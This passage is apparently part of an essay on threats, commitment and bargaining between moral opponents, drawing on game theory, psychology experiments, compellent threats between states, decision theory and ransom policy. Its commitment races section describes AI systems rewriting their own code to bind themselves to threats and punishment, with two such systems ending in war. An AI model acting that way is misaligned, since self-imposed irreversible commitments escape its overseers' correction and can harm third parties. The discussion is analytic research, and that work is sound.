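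Pei shows that moderation can return if the same parties bargain repeatedly and each division becomes the starting point for the next. A party then loses more by giving way, because doing so sets a precedent. If the parties are patient and can commit easily, there are equilibria in which they demand equal shares almost every time. But wasteful equilibria remain, and a threatener who expects to meet each target only once doesn't need to worry about setting a precedent.

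With more than two parties, the outcome depends heavily on how many of them have to agree. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that if everyone can commit to rejecting low offers, there is always an inefficient equilibrium under unanimity rule, while all equilibria are efficient under any majority rule. A majority can presumably make a deal without someone who holds out for too much, but this wouldn't work with Alice unless the majority could also stop her cruelty.

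### Reputations for stubbornness

Bargainers who are willing to back down may pretend that they are not. In a model that Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul published in 2000, each party privately knows whether it is willing to back down. If a few people never do, a flexible bargainer has a reason to imitate them, and can build a reputation for being committed. Each side then waits for the other to give in.

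Suppose that each party insists on 75% of the surplus, so whoever concedes gets 25%, and that each year of delay reduces the value of a settlement by 10%. A party that waits another year loses 10% of the 25% it could have by conceding, or 2.5 points. If the other concedes first, it gains 50 points. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance that the other concedes is at least 5% a year. In equilibrium each concedes at about that rate, so it takes ten years on average for one of them to give in. Two people who never back down would wait forever. If Alice threatens to mistreat animals for as long as Bob refuses to pay, the animals suffer throughout the delay.

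*Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) also derives a war of attrition, but without assuming that any negotiator is stubborn by nature. In its model, commitments wear off at random, and negotiators who are no longer bound can make new ones.

Alice may also care about her reputation. If she backed down after Bob refused and they settled at 6 each, she would get 2 more than if she carried out the threat. But each later target who yields gives her an extra 4, so she gains overall if carrying out the threat leads, on average, to more than 0.5 additional targets yielding. A threat can therefore be worth carrying out even for someone who never committed herself to doing so. The danger that it will be carried out is greatest if Bob also has an audience and wants a reputation for refusing.

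### Commitment races

If a commitment works best when the other side is still flexible, each party has a reason to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes how this could lead to disaster. He is concerned with agents who choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how they came to face their options. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if doing so now has the best expected consequences, and makes threats whenever it expects them to work.

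The game of Chicken shows the advantage of going first. Two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Committing "first" here means committing before learning of the other agent's commitment, even if that commitment was made earlier. An agent that learns of a commitment before making its own has to adapt to it, so an agent can benefit from committing before it finds out too much. With the numbers above, Alice can rationally bind herself without checking whether Bob has already bound himself to refuse, as long as she thinks there is less than a two-in-three chance that he has.

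In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems each rewrite themselves to resist and punish bullies. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other sets the limit at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, they are committed to war because each counts the other's demand as bullying.

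Two bargaining rules that differ only slightly can still prevent agreement. In Tomasik's example with an 80% chance of victory for the deep ecologists, Nash's rule gives the animal welfarists 33.3 and the ecologists 88.9, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives them 33.5 and 88.8. If the ecologists insist on their share under Nash's rule and the welfarists insist on theirs under the other, no agreement can satisfy both. The ecologists then get 80 and the welfarists 20, so the ecologists lose about 9 and the welfarists about 13 over a difference of about 0.2. If each had adopted the other's rule, their demands would have been compatible.

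Kokotajlo argues that agents clever enough to bind themselves may still do so too soon, even if they see this danger. They would all benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the others. To the objection that people seldom fight costly battles over threats today, he replies that an AI system might bind itself just by changing its code, and might be easier to believe and harder to punish than a person. A friend of his used to tell her parents, as a toddler, that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, but luckily she had no way to bind herself to the threat.

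Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is serious, and nobody has shown how likely such races are. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, suggested a solution in which each party avoids being influenced by refusing to model the other until it has committed. But within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining claim is that the method might prevent disaster when the two demands add up to only slightly more than there is to divide.

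### Commitments that depend on the other side's

A party can reduce the risk of a collision by making its commitment depend on the other party's. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea to a 1956 essay by Schelling, who saw that a bargainer may have to commit to a conditional choice. A threat is already conditional, since Alice will be cruel only if Bob refuses, and cooperation can be conditional too.

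Mutual threats form a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each party does better by making a certain choice whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither made it. Unconditional promises do not solve it, because if Alice renounced threats, Bob would still gain by threatening her. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that such promises can help in games where ruling out a threat is enough to make others cooperate, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

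Two parties can avoid threats if each promises not to make them on the condition that the other promises the same. Suppose Alice and Bob each hand their decisions to a computer program that can read the other program's code. Each program makes no threats if the other program is identical, and threatens otherwise. Neither party can then gain by switching to a different program. Alice and Bob still get 6 each if they agree, and if the talks fail they get 5 each instead of −5.

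DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this approach to private information. In their example, two countries may go to war over territory. The second country could avoid war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover the army's weak point, which the first country could then attack. So the second country refuses inspection, and if the first country thinks the army is probably weak, they go to war even though it is strong. The second country could safely let inspectors in only if the first had bound itself not to exploit the weak point.

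DiGiovanni and Clifton give each party a device that can make its actions and disclosures depend on the other parties' devices. Each party reveals its information and follows an agreed plan if the others have devices that do the same. Otherwise, it punishes the party that deviated and reveals nothing to it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the parties can then reach any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each at least as much as it could secure under punishment. If Bob could use such a device to show Alice how much he minded, she would not have to guess, and no animal would have to suffer because she guessed wrong.

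They also show how to build such devices from programs that simulate one another. Each program has a small chance of cooperating without checking, which keeps the simulations from going on forever. This makes each program slightly exploitable, but the programs no longer have to be exact copies to cooperate.

The same theorem allows outcomes that Bob would hate. Since Alice can hold him down to −4, a deal that gives her 10 and him 2 meets the theorem's conditions as well as an equal split does. Conditional commitments can therefore prevent the waste of carrying out a threat but still leave the extortion in place. The parties also have to agree on which outcome their devices should bring about, and they could disagree about what is fair, as the two AI systems did.

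The devices also require each side to place a lot of trust in what it is shown. Alice has to know that the code Bob shows her is the code that will act for him, and by reading it she may learn secrets that his program has not yet agreed to release. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of the two agents could inspect each other inside a sealed system, which would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything forbidden. They acknowledge that today's institutions and AI systems lack the necessary abilities, and that developers working separately might build devices that can't read one another. Their model also assumes that the parties choose their devices simultaneously. If one party visibly binds itself before the other has chosen, it can still gain the advantage.

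Committing in smaller steps might help with the race itself. In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025), players take turns committing to small payments to one another. They can reach any outcome with the highest total payoff, as long as everyone prefers it to some equilibrium of the original game. A single round of unlimited commitments doesn't always allow this. But the proof assumes that the players know all the payoffs, so it doesn't cover the kind of secret that leads Alice to ask for too much.

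### Why contracts help both trade and threats

The contracts that hold Paul to his promise can also hold Alice to her threat, and they can make her promises more valuable. One of Fearon's explanations for war is that a state may reject a good deal because it expects the other to break it. Bob has the same worry about giving in to Alice, since she could take his units and repeat the threat the next day. If she can bind herself not to threaten him again, giving in becomes more attractive to him. She may then have to carry out fewer threats, but she has more reason to make them because Bob is more likely to give in.

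Better contract enforcement prevents some threats from being carried out but causes others to be. Targets no longer mistake real threats for bluffs, and they can trust a threatener who promises to stop after one payment. But more people find threats worth making, and a target who has committed to refusing can no longer back down when the threatener has also committed to carrying out the threat. Suppose people make 10 threats when contracts are weak and carry out half of them. If strong contracts cut the share carried out to 10% but raise the number of threats to 100, people carry out 10 threats instead of 5.

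## Evidence from experiments and conflicts between states

Models can show when a threat is worth making, but not how often people make threats, give in to them or carry them out. Psychologists have studied threats in bargaining games since 1960, and political scientists have counted threats of war between states. Few of these bargainers had opposed moral aims, but experiments on values that people refuse to trade for money come closer to the case of Alice and Bob.

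### The trucking game

In 1960 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss had pairs of people play a game in which each ran a trucking company, Acme or Bolt, and earned more the faster their truck arrived. Their short routes shared a stretch of road with room for only one truck at a time, so they did best by taking turns. Each also had a longer road of their own.

In some pairs neither player had a gate, in some only Acme had one, and in others both did. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong explains that when only Acme had a gate and Bolt tried to use the main road, Acme could close the gate, force Bolt to back up, then reopen it and drive through.

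In *Social Psychological Threat Research*, a review of such experiments, Ramsey (1974) reports that pairs without gates bargained most successfully, pairs with one gate did less well, and pairs with two did worst. *The Face of Bargaining* describes the same pattern and adds that only the pairs without threats were able to maximise their payoffs.

In the trucking game, giving the second player a gate made matters worse, which Nash's model would not predict. In that model, if Alice and Bob have equal threats, the threats cancel out and each still gets 6. Deutsch and Krauss had assumed that people with a conflict of interest will use a threat if they have one, and that the target will see it as hostile and resist or make threats in return. Nash's bargainers never respond this way, because they go straight to a binding agreement.

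When Deutsch and Krauss repeated the experiment and let the players talk, the gates did as much damage as before. In a later study, players did better if the experimenters had told them beforehand to propose fair terms, and talking helped more after a deadlock than before one. In another experiment, people who lost face in front of an audience that mattered to them were more likely to retaliate. Parties to a moral dispute often have such an audience in their supporters.

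### When threats did less damage

Other psychologists doubted that threats always have this effect. In 1966 Shomer, Davis and Harold Kelley tried a version of the game without the longer road. Letting both players make threats no longer led to bad outcomes. The players treated the threats more as signals and, at least in the short run, cooperated more. A quarrel over the main road may be easier to keep up if each player has another route.

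In this respect Bob is more like a player with no other road. He can refuse to trade with Alice, but he can't escape the effects of her cruelty. That might make him more eager to settle. Alice, however, can manage without him, so only Bob is short of alternatives.

Kelley also emphasised whether the target sees a threat as legitimate, and by 1973 Deutsch agreed that this mattered. People may accept a threat from someone of higher status or in greater need without becoming hostile. Moral opponents are unlikely to see each other's threats as legitimate. Bob, for example, thinks Alice has no right to mistreat animals or to be paid for sparing them.

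Threats can also work well for the person making them. In a competitive two-player game, Horai and Tedeschi found that targets complied more when threats were more credible and the punishment was larger. Ramsey says this seems to contradict the trucking results, but Horai and Tedeschi measured whether the target complied, while Deutsch and Krauss measured how well the pair did together, which a threat can reduce even when it raises the threatener's own payoff.

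Several other results in Ramsey's review fit the idea of leverage. People relied on threats considerably less when punishing the target meant a greater loss for themselves. Players with large resources made more threats against weak opponents, and fewer as the two became more equal. But the same studies suggest that bargaining was more profitable when the players' threats were less equal, so the number of threats is a poor guide to the damage they do. In another study, people thought a threatener they disliked was more likely to carry out a threat than one they liked. If that holds outside the laboratory, opponents who despise each other may make fewer mistakes about who is bluffing.

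These experiments are better evidence about how people react to threats than about how much harm the threats of moral opponents would do. A closed gate costs the other player some earnings, and whoever closed it can reopen it a moment later, whereas Alice's threat is binding and its victims are animals. Ramsey also warns that laboratory players have clearer rules and messages than most people in real conflicts.

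### How often threats between states succeed

Threats of war have much higher stakes. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists 210 cases in which one or more states demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. Schelling called such threats *compellent*, to distinguish them from *deterrent* threats, which are meant to stop the target from doing something. Alice's threat is compellent because she demands that Bob hand over resources.

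The target complied in full in 87 of the 210 cases (41.4%). The table shows how this rate varied with the state making the threat, which Sechser calls the challenger.

| Cases | Number | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger did not | 47 | 59.6% |
| Challenger had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 33 | 18.2% |
| All other cases | 177 | 45.8% |
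| Challenger mobilised troops or displayed force | 162 | 50.0% |
| Challenger did not | 48 | 12.5% |
| Challenger was a democracy | 65 | 40.0% |
| Challenger was not | 145 | 42.1% |

A success rate of about 41% could be enough to make threats worthwhile. In the earlier example, Alice's threat was worth making if Bob would yield more than a third of the time. If he yielded in 41.4% of cases and she carried out the threat in the rest, she would average about 6.5 and he would average about −1.5. Compared with the fair deal of 6 each, she would gain about 0.5 and he would lose about 7.5.

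That calculation assumes that challengers carry out every failed threat, which we cannot infer from the 41.4% figure. Some of the other 123 targets gave the challenger part of what it wanted, and a challenger whose target refuses can also back down. Sechser includes threats that may have been bluffs, and demands that the challenger may have hoped the target would reject to give it an excuse for war, because the target could not have known at the time which threats were sincere.

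Even when a target complies fully, it may do so only after some fighting. A later book by Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann uses a stricter test. According to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of the book, they count a threat as successful only if the target complied before the challenger had to use force.

### Why powerful states did not do better

Surprisingly, challengers with larger military budgets and nuclear weapons succeeded less often. Sechser suggests that giving in to a powerful state is more dangerous for the target's reputation, so the target has more reason to stand firm. Others have argued that giving in to a compellent threat invites further demands.

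Nuclear threats may also fail because the challenger would have so much to lose by carrying them out. *Standoffs*, a book chapter that examines more than 200 compellent threats, finds that nuclear states were no more successful than others, even when they had more nuclear weapons than the target. It argues that few targets believe the challenger would use nuclear weapons, because its own survival is rarely at stake in such disputes. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, are somewhat less sceptical. They find that 30 percent of attempts at nuclear compellence succeeded, and they expect being able to do far more nuclear damage than the opponent to help in some crises.

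These failures give Bob little reason to expect Alice's threat to fail. A state that launches a nuclear attack could lose almost everything, while Alice has a leverage of 9. Her threat is therefore much easier to believe than a nuclear threat over a border dispute, though far less destructive.

Most of the states were not fighting over morality. Sechser finds territorial demands in 123 of the cases and demands for policy changes in 99, with some cases including both. The policy demands range from import tariffs to the treatment of ethnic groups. Those about ethnic groups are probably the closest to moral bargaining, but the 41.4% figure covers all these issues together.

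Sechser also had to choose a baseline. When the United States threatened China over Taiwan in the 1950s, Americans could see the threat as deterring an invasion, while China could see it as forcing the country to accept an unnatural division. Sechser avoids deciding who was right by asking whether a demand would change the material facts. This rule is practical, but it lets a state do what the patient meat eater did. If a state seizes an island and then threatens anyone who tries to take it back, Sechser treats the threat as deterrent and leaves it out.

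### Threats that never appear in the data

A list of threats between states leaves out cases where the target gives way before anyone threatens it, which makes threats look less effective than they are. It also leaves out cases where a state never makes a threat because it expects the threat to fail, which makes threats look more effective than they are.

Suppose that in 60 of 100 disputes, the weaker side expects a threat and concedes before one is made. The other 40 lead to open threats, of which 16 succeed. A historian who counted only the open threats would find a success rate of 40%, although the stronger side got its way in 76 disputes. Now suppose instead that nobody concedes early, but in 50 of the disputes the stronger side sees that its target would refuse and makes no threat. If threats succeed in 20 of the other 50, the historian again finds 40%, but only 20% would have succeeded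 if threats had been made in all 100 disputes.

Selection can even reverse the apparent effect of a threat's credibility. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) considers deterrent threats that a state makes after another state has challenged it. If the defender has a formal alliance with a smaller state, rivals can see that it may fight to protect that state. Cautious rivals stay away, so those who issue a challenge anyway tend to be unusually determined, and a further threat is unlikely to stop them. Among recorded crises, threats therefore tend to fail where they are most credible, but the alliance may have prevented many other crises, which do not appear in the record.

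The same problem would arise if we compared people who pay threateners with people who refuse. Suppose someone known to pay receives 20 threats and the threateners carry out 2 of them, while someone known to refuse receives 1 threat, which the threatener carries out. The rate is 10% for the first person and 100% for the second, but the second suffers one carried-out threat instead of two. To judge a policy of refusing, one has to count the threats it prevents as well as those it fails to stop.

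Selection may also explain part of the large difference between threats with and without a display of force. States that are willing to fight are probably more likely to move troops, and a target may have other ways of knowing that they are willing. Moving troops could also convince the target that the challenger is serious. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a Stanford thesis, uses more than 124,000 archival documents to catalogue American presidents' compellent threats and mobilisations since 1970. Its results cast doubt on the theory that costly signals make threats more effective, and on theories about reputation.

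For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether compelling a state is more difficult than deterring it. Sechser compares his 41.4% success rate for threats meant to compel with the rates of 59% and 50% that two earlier studies found for deterrent threats made on behalf of another state. The lower rate for compelling fits the common view that people resist giving up what they have, especially if it means public humiliation. But states may choose to deter and to compel in very different circumstances, and Sechser calls the comparison tentative.

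### When people refuse to put a price on a value

The bargaining models treat Bob's concern for animals as a number that he can weigh against money, but many people refuse to weigh some of their values like this. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) calls a value *sacred* if a moral community treats it as infinitely important and rejects any comparison with ordinary goods. Trading a sacred value for money is a *taboo trade-off*, while a choice between two sacred values is a *tragic trade-off*.

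In their first experiment, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political groups. They asked for the students' reactions to ordinary purchases, such as food and houses, and to taboo trades, such as markets in votes, body organs and the right to adopt orphans. Average outrage on a 7-point scale was 2.68 for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the taboo trades. Libertarians hardly objected to either, but liberals, conservatives and socialists were much more offended by the taboo trades.

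Just thinking about the taboo trades also made some students more willing to help a campaign against selling adoption rights. Liberals who rated their willingness before seeing the list of trades averaged 4.35 out of 7, and those who rated it afterwards averaged 5.68. For conservatives the averages were 4.48 and 5.46. Proposing a taboo trade may therefore strengthen opposition even if nobody is tempted to accept it.

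The second experiment is closer to a ransom demand. Its 228 participants each read one of eight versions of a story about a hospital director called Robert. In half of the versions, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old, Johnny, or keep the money for equipment and salaries. Some participants read that Robert decided quickly, and others that he thought for a long time. Outrage was lowest, at 1.51, when he quickly chose to save Johnny, and highest, at 5.71, when he took a long time and kept the money. People judged him more harshly for hesitating even when he saved Johnny.

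Other participants read a version in which Robert had one liver and had to choose between two dying boys. They were less outraged on average if he deliberated (3.18) than if he decided quickly (4.37).

The taboo against putting a price on a sacred value could help a threatener. If Alice demands money to spare the animals, paying at once resembles saving Johnny, while refusing in order to keep the money resembles the choice that people condemned most. Bob's supporters might blame him for even working out what the animals are worth to him. He might do better to describe the choice as tragic, because paying Alice would put other animals at risk from future threats. However, nobody was threatening Robert, and people may judge a refusal differently if someone is deliberately creating the danger. Tetlock and colleagues did not test this.

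Alice could also demand that Bob give up his cause, for example by ending his campaign against cruelty. Paying him to do so would be the usual kind of taboo trade-off, in which someone gives up a moral value for money. In *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, Sloman describes an experiment by the political scientist Timothy Ryan, who offered participants extra money if they let the researchers donate to a lobby group that the participants opposed. Relatively few people with strong moral convictions accepted. By contrast, most of Pelc's respondents said they would accept his hypothetical donation swap, perhaps because it did not require them to take money for themselves or support the other side.

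### Money and symbolic concessions in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict

The same resistance appears among people involved in a violent conflict. *Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) describes experiments with Israeli and Palestinian participants on compromises over issues they considered sacred. Material incentives increased violent opposition to compromise. Opposition fell if the adversary made a symbolic compromise over one of its own sacred values. Sloman notes that such gestures can include an apology for past behaviour.

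In the bargaining model, adding a payment to a deal can only make it more attractive to the person who receives it. If Bob values a compromise at 3 units and Alice adds 2, he should value it at 5. The experiments suggest that he might take the payment as an insult and value the deal at less than 3. An apology might make the deal acceptable to him, even though it would transfer no resources. The model may therefore overestimate how easily money can settle a moral dispute, and it leaves out concessions that work because they are painful to the side making them.

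These findings probably apply better to parties with firm moral aims than the trucking game results do. Atran and Axelrod, in *Reframing Sacred Values*, point out that many studies of sacred values rely on American students who volunteer to take part. Their own work used random samples of three publics in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and they interviewed leaders on both sides to compare their views with those of the people they led. A leader who would privately accept a payment may have to reject it if accepting would outrage supporters.

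Ginges and colleagues tested offers, however, and threats may have a different effect. *What Sustains Wars* argues, on the basis of behavioural and brain studies, that both punishments and material incentives could backfire with the most devoted fighters. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts*, a study of Israelis' attitudes, found partial support for the idea that information about losses can help to resolve such conflicts, but the effect depended on the audience. Information about a concrete future danger to their country's democracy could change the attitudes of non-religious Israelis. This information is a warning by Schelling's definition, because the people giving it would not cause the loss. The same loss might provoke more resistance if an enemy threatened to inflict it.

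People can also come to see an issue as sacred during a dispute. Sloman describes an experiment by Morgan Marietta in which students read about issues such as gun ownership and the death penalty. Those who read absolutist arguments that did not mention consequences were more likely to say that the issue was too important for normal democratic politics, though their opinions on the issue did not change. Sloman also reports that Iran's leaders campaigned to persuade the public that having nuclear weapons was a sacred right.

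A leader who succeeds in this gains something like a commitment, since supporters would punish any concession. The commitment could protect the leader from threats if the other side recognizes it in time. If the other side's leader has done the same, neither can back down without being called a traitor, even if both would privately prefer a deal.

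## Refusing to give in

Bob could refuse every threat. In the earlier example, Alice ends with 10 if he gives in, 4 if he refuses and she carries out her threat, and 6 if she makes a fair deal instead. If she is sure he will refuse, she does best to make the fair deal, which also leaves Bob with 6.

### When refusal prevents threats

This defence works only if Alice knows that Bob refuses threats and believes that he will keep refusing. She may doubt him, since people who would eventually give in also have reason to claim that they never do. Bob has to adopt the policy, and Alice has to learn of it, before she commits herself, because afterwards his refusal can no longer change what she does. She also has to care whether Bob gives in. Someone who enjoys cruelty, or who wants to frighten a different target, may go ahead even if Bob is certain to refuse.

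These conditions rarely all hold, so refusal usually prevents only some threats. Compared with the fair deal, Bob loses 4 units if he gives in and 10 if Alice carries out her threat. Suppose that 100 people in his position each meet someone who threatens anyone known to give in. If they all give in, they lose a total of 400 units. If they all refuse, but 40 of the threats are still made and carried out, the total loss is also 400. Refusal is therefore the better policy for them only if it prevents more than 60% of threats.

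### A blackmailer who predicts the answer

Even if refusing is the best policy, paying can look like the better choice once a threat has arrived. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, argue that a rational person would refuse anyway. In their example, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target, and its publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the information unless the target pays $1,000 within 24 hours. Nothing else can stop it. She can predict the target's response perfectly, and she starts the program only if she expects the target to pay. The target then receives a letter demanding the money.

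Both standard theories of rational choice imply that the target should pay. *Causal decision theory* compares what each act would bring about, and *evidential decision theory* compares how good it would be to learn that one had done each act. The program is already running, so on either comparison losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this reasoning, so she blackmails people who follow it.

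Yudkowsky and Soares propose *functional decision theory* instead. An agent who follows it treats her choice as the output of a fixed decision procedure, which an accurate predictor can also work out. She asks which output would have the best results, including its effects on the prediction. If the output is to pay, the blackmailer sends the letter and she loses $1,000. If the output is to refuse, the blackmailer foresees this and sends no letter. She therefore refuses, and she never receives a letter if the blackmailer is a perfect predictor.

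She doesn't refuse whatever the odds, however. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. Refusing then loses $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for paying, so the agent refuses even with the letter in her hand. The two policies are equally good at an error rate of 0.1%. At 0.11%, refusing would lose $1,100 on average, so she would pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011% as a rate at which she pays, but their own method gives an average loss of only $110 at that rate, so this is probably a slip.)

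### Whether to refuse once the threat has arrived

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, imagines that someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer predicts people extremely reliably, but not infallibly, and the victim will certainly never face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks the victim would be insane not to pay. People who refuse may receive fewer such demands, but this victim has already received one. He admits that neither he nor those who disagree can prove their judgement from neutral premises.

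Schwarz also doubts that agents who follow functional decision theory do better overall. Among people already facing blackmail, those who pay do better. Over a lifetime, people known to refuse may do better because they face less blackmail, but this depends on their surroundings. The theory's followers would do worse than others if someone set out to punish them for following it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such a case is unfair, and claim success only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on how people act and not on how they reach their decisions. They acknowledge having no formal definition of fairness. Alice's threat seems fair in their sense, since she cares only about whether Bob would pay.

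MacAskill (2019) also rejects functional decision theory. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he describes two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. The right one is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right box. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. The theory says you should take the left box and burn, because if your procedure chose left, she would almost certainly have foreseen it and not put the bomb there. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory should tell people to take the best option when they know exactly what each one will bring. By that principle, if Bob knows that Alice has bound herself, he should pay and end with 2 rather than −4.

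Abram Demski replied in the comments that people should judge a policy by its average result, using the odds they had before they knew the outcome. By that standard, taking the left box is an excellent policy because it nearly always saves $100. But someone looking at the bomb may reasonably ask why they should die for the sake of cases that did not happen. Levinstein and Soares defended functional decision theory again in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020), but philosophers are still attacking it, for instance in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026).

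The two sides disagree less about what Bob should do before anyone threatens him. MacAskill suggests judging acts and dispositions separately, so that it can be best to be the sort of person who refuses blackmail even if each refusal is a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a follower of causal decision theory would pay for the chance to bind herself to refuse. Both views therefore allow Bob to bind himself early. They disagree if he has not done so when the threat arrives, or if Alice made her prediction before he thought of binding himself. In the second case, causal decision theory gives him no reason to bind himself, because he can no longer affect her prediction.

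Another of MacAskill's objections matters more for moral threats. Someone can predict a choice without modelling the reasoning behind it, perhaps just by knowing that Scots tend to choose one way and the English another. Functional decision theory gives Bob a reason to refuse if Alice has studied his reasoning, but she might threaten him only because most animal welfare campaigners have paid in the past. If his decision has no connection with theirs, it doesn't affect her prediction, and the theory seems to tell him to pay.

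Schwarz suggests that a person can also become someone who refuses by caring about something besides the payoffs. A proud or vengeful person may prefer ruin to giving in, and can then refuse on ordinary causal reasoning. To refuse for this reason, Bob would have to value the satisfaction of refusing at more than 6 units, the difference between 2 and −4. He would have to care more about standing up to Alice than about the additional harm to the animals, which would be odd for someone with his moral aims.

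### Threateners who ignore refusals

Bob's policy also fails if Alice has committed to making and carrying out her threat no matter what he has decided. The table gives Alice's payoff first.

| | Bob refuses all threats | Bob gives in |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice threatens only people who would give in** | 6 and 6 | 10 and 2 |
| **Alice threatens regardless** | 4 and −4 | 10 and 2 |

Bob's refusal to give in leads to another commitment race. Alice does better to take the refusal into account if it is already fixed, but Bob does better to give in if Alice's decision to ignore his refusal is already fixed.

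Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by assuming a blackmailer who starts the program only when she expects payment. A blackmailer who started it regardless of the target's policy would have the same effect on the calculation as a mistaken prediction. If more than one blackmailer in 1,000 did this, a target following functional decision theory would pay.

Bob could answer that he makes no exception for people who ignore refusals, because if he did, every threatener would have a reason to ignore them. A farmer should still harvest a field that yields very little, because nobody made the soil poor to influence the farmer. Alice, by contrast, would have bound herself because she expected to gain from it. This is a good reason for Bob to settle on refusal if other threateners can still see his policy and adjust to it. But it doesn't help the animals when he meets a threatener who committed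 before learning his policy.

### Giving in some of the time

Yudkowsky has proposed a partial form of refusal for unfair offers. *Probabilistic Negotiation* explains it with an example in which two people divide $10. One proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. Suppose the second person thinks $5 each is fair, but the first demands $6. The second should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first then gets slightly less than $5 on average, and so gains nothing by asking for too much. The second gets about $3.33 on average, but would get nothing by always refusing such offers.

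This works well for honest disagreements about what is fair, such as whether to use Nash's rule or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule in Tomasik's example. If the ecologists demanded their share under Nash's rule, the welfarists could accept more than 98% of the time, and the ecologists would still have no reason to ask for more than their share under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

The same method gives much less encouraging results for threats. Alice's demand of 10 stops being worthwhile if Bob gives in less than a third of the time. He can give in more often to smaller demands, as the table shows. The last column is his average payoff if she makes the threat anyway and he gives in almost as often as he safely can.

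| Alice's demand | Bob must give in less often than | Bob's average if she threatens anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 67% | 2 |
| 8 | 50% | 0 |
| 9 | 40% | −1.2 |
| 10 | 33% | −2 |

Partial refusal is better for him than never giving in, but if Alice demands 10 despite the policy, she carries out the threat more than two-thirds of the time.

Under this policy, the target can give in much more often when carrying out the threat would badly hurt the person making it. If it took 50 units from Alice instead of 1, she would end with −45, and Bob could give in almost 93% of the time without making her demand of 10 worthwhile. If it took only 0.1 units and there were no gains from trade to lose, Bob would have to refuse about 98% of the time. Partial refusal therefore prevents the least harm when the threatener has the most leverage.

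Bob also has to know roughly how much Alice would lose from the threat and what she would get without it. If he overestimates her loss, he will give in too often and make threats worthwhile. He also needs a way to bind himself to the result of a random draw. If the result is to refuse, he will be just as tempted to give in as someone who had planned to refuse every time.

### Evidence from ransom policies

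Some governments refuse to make concessions to terrorist kidnappers, while others often pay. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compared three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. Using a statistical model that allows the average rate of kidnapping to change at particular points in time, they estimate that kidnappers' successes in negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, and 26% to 57% more from 1978 to 2013, depending on the group of countries.

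If these estimates measure the effect of conceding, 164 to 187 kidnappings would happen with concessions for every 100 without them, so refusing would prevent about 39% to 47% of kidnappings. For the longer period, it would prevent about 21% to 36%. Bob needs refusal to prevent more than 60% of threats, so neither range would be enough for him. His threshold comes from his own payoffs, and a government would have to compare the kidnappings it prevents with what happens to hostages when it refuses.

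The estimates may also reflect other causes. A group that grows stronger may both kidnap more people and win more concessions, even if the concessions don't encourage kidnapping. Countries that concede may have more citizens working in dangerous places. A drop in kidnapping after a government stops conceding is hard to interpret for similar reasons. HSToday reports that kidnappings in Latin America declined as governments destroyed the groups responsible, often through brutal repression, and that embassy takeovers declined partly because governments fortified their embassies. Both trends strengthened the belief that refusing concessions deterred kidnappers.

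Brian Jenkins of the RAND Corporation has called the evidence for deterrence "meager and unconvincing", according to The Times of Israel. He thinks destroying the organisations that kidnap people is more effective. He still sees sound reasons to refuse. One reason that does not depend on deterrence is to keep money from groups that would use it for more attacks.

Kidnappers may not believe that a government will refuse. The writer Joel Simon told PopMatters that the United States does negotiate when militants capture a soldier or a government unjustly imprisons an American, and that it refuses only in fairly limited circumstances. *Four Myths About Ransoms* says that most other countries' policies also vary from case to case. It also reports that an American official told the family of James Foley, whom ISIS later beheaded, that they could face prosecution if they paid a ransom. Such a warning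 makes refusal more believable, because relatives might otherwise pay when the government won't.

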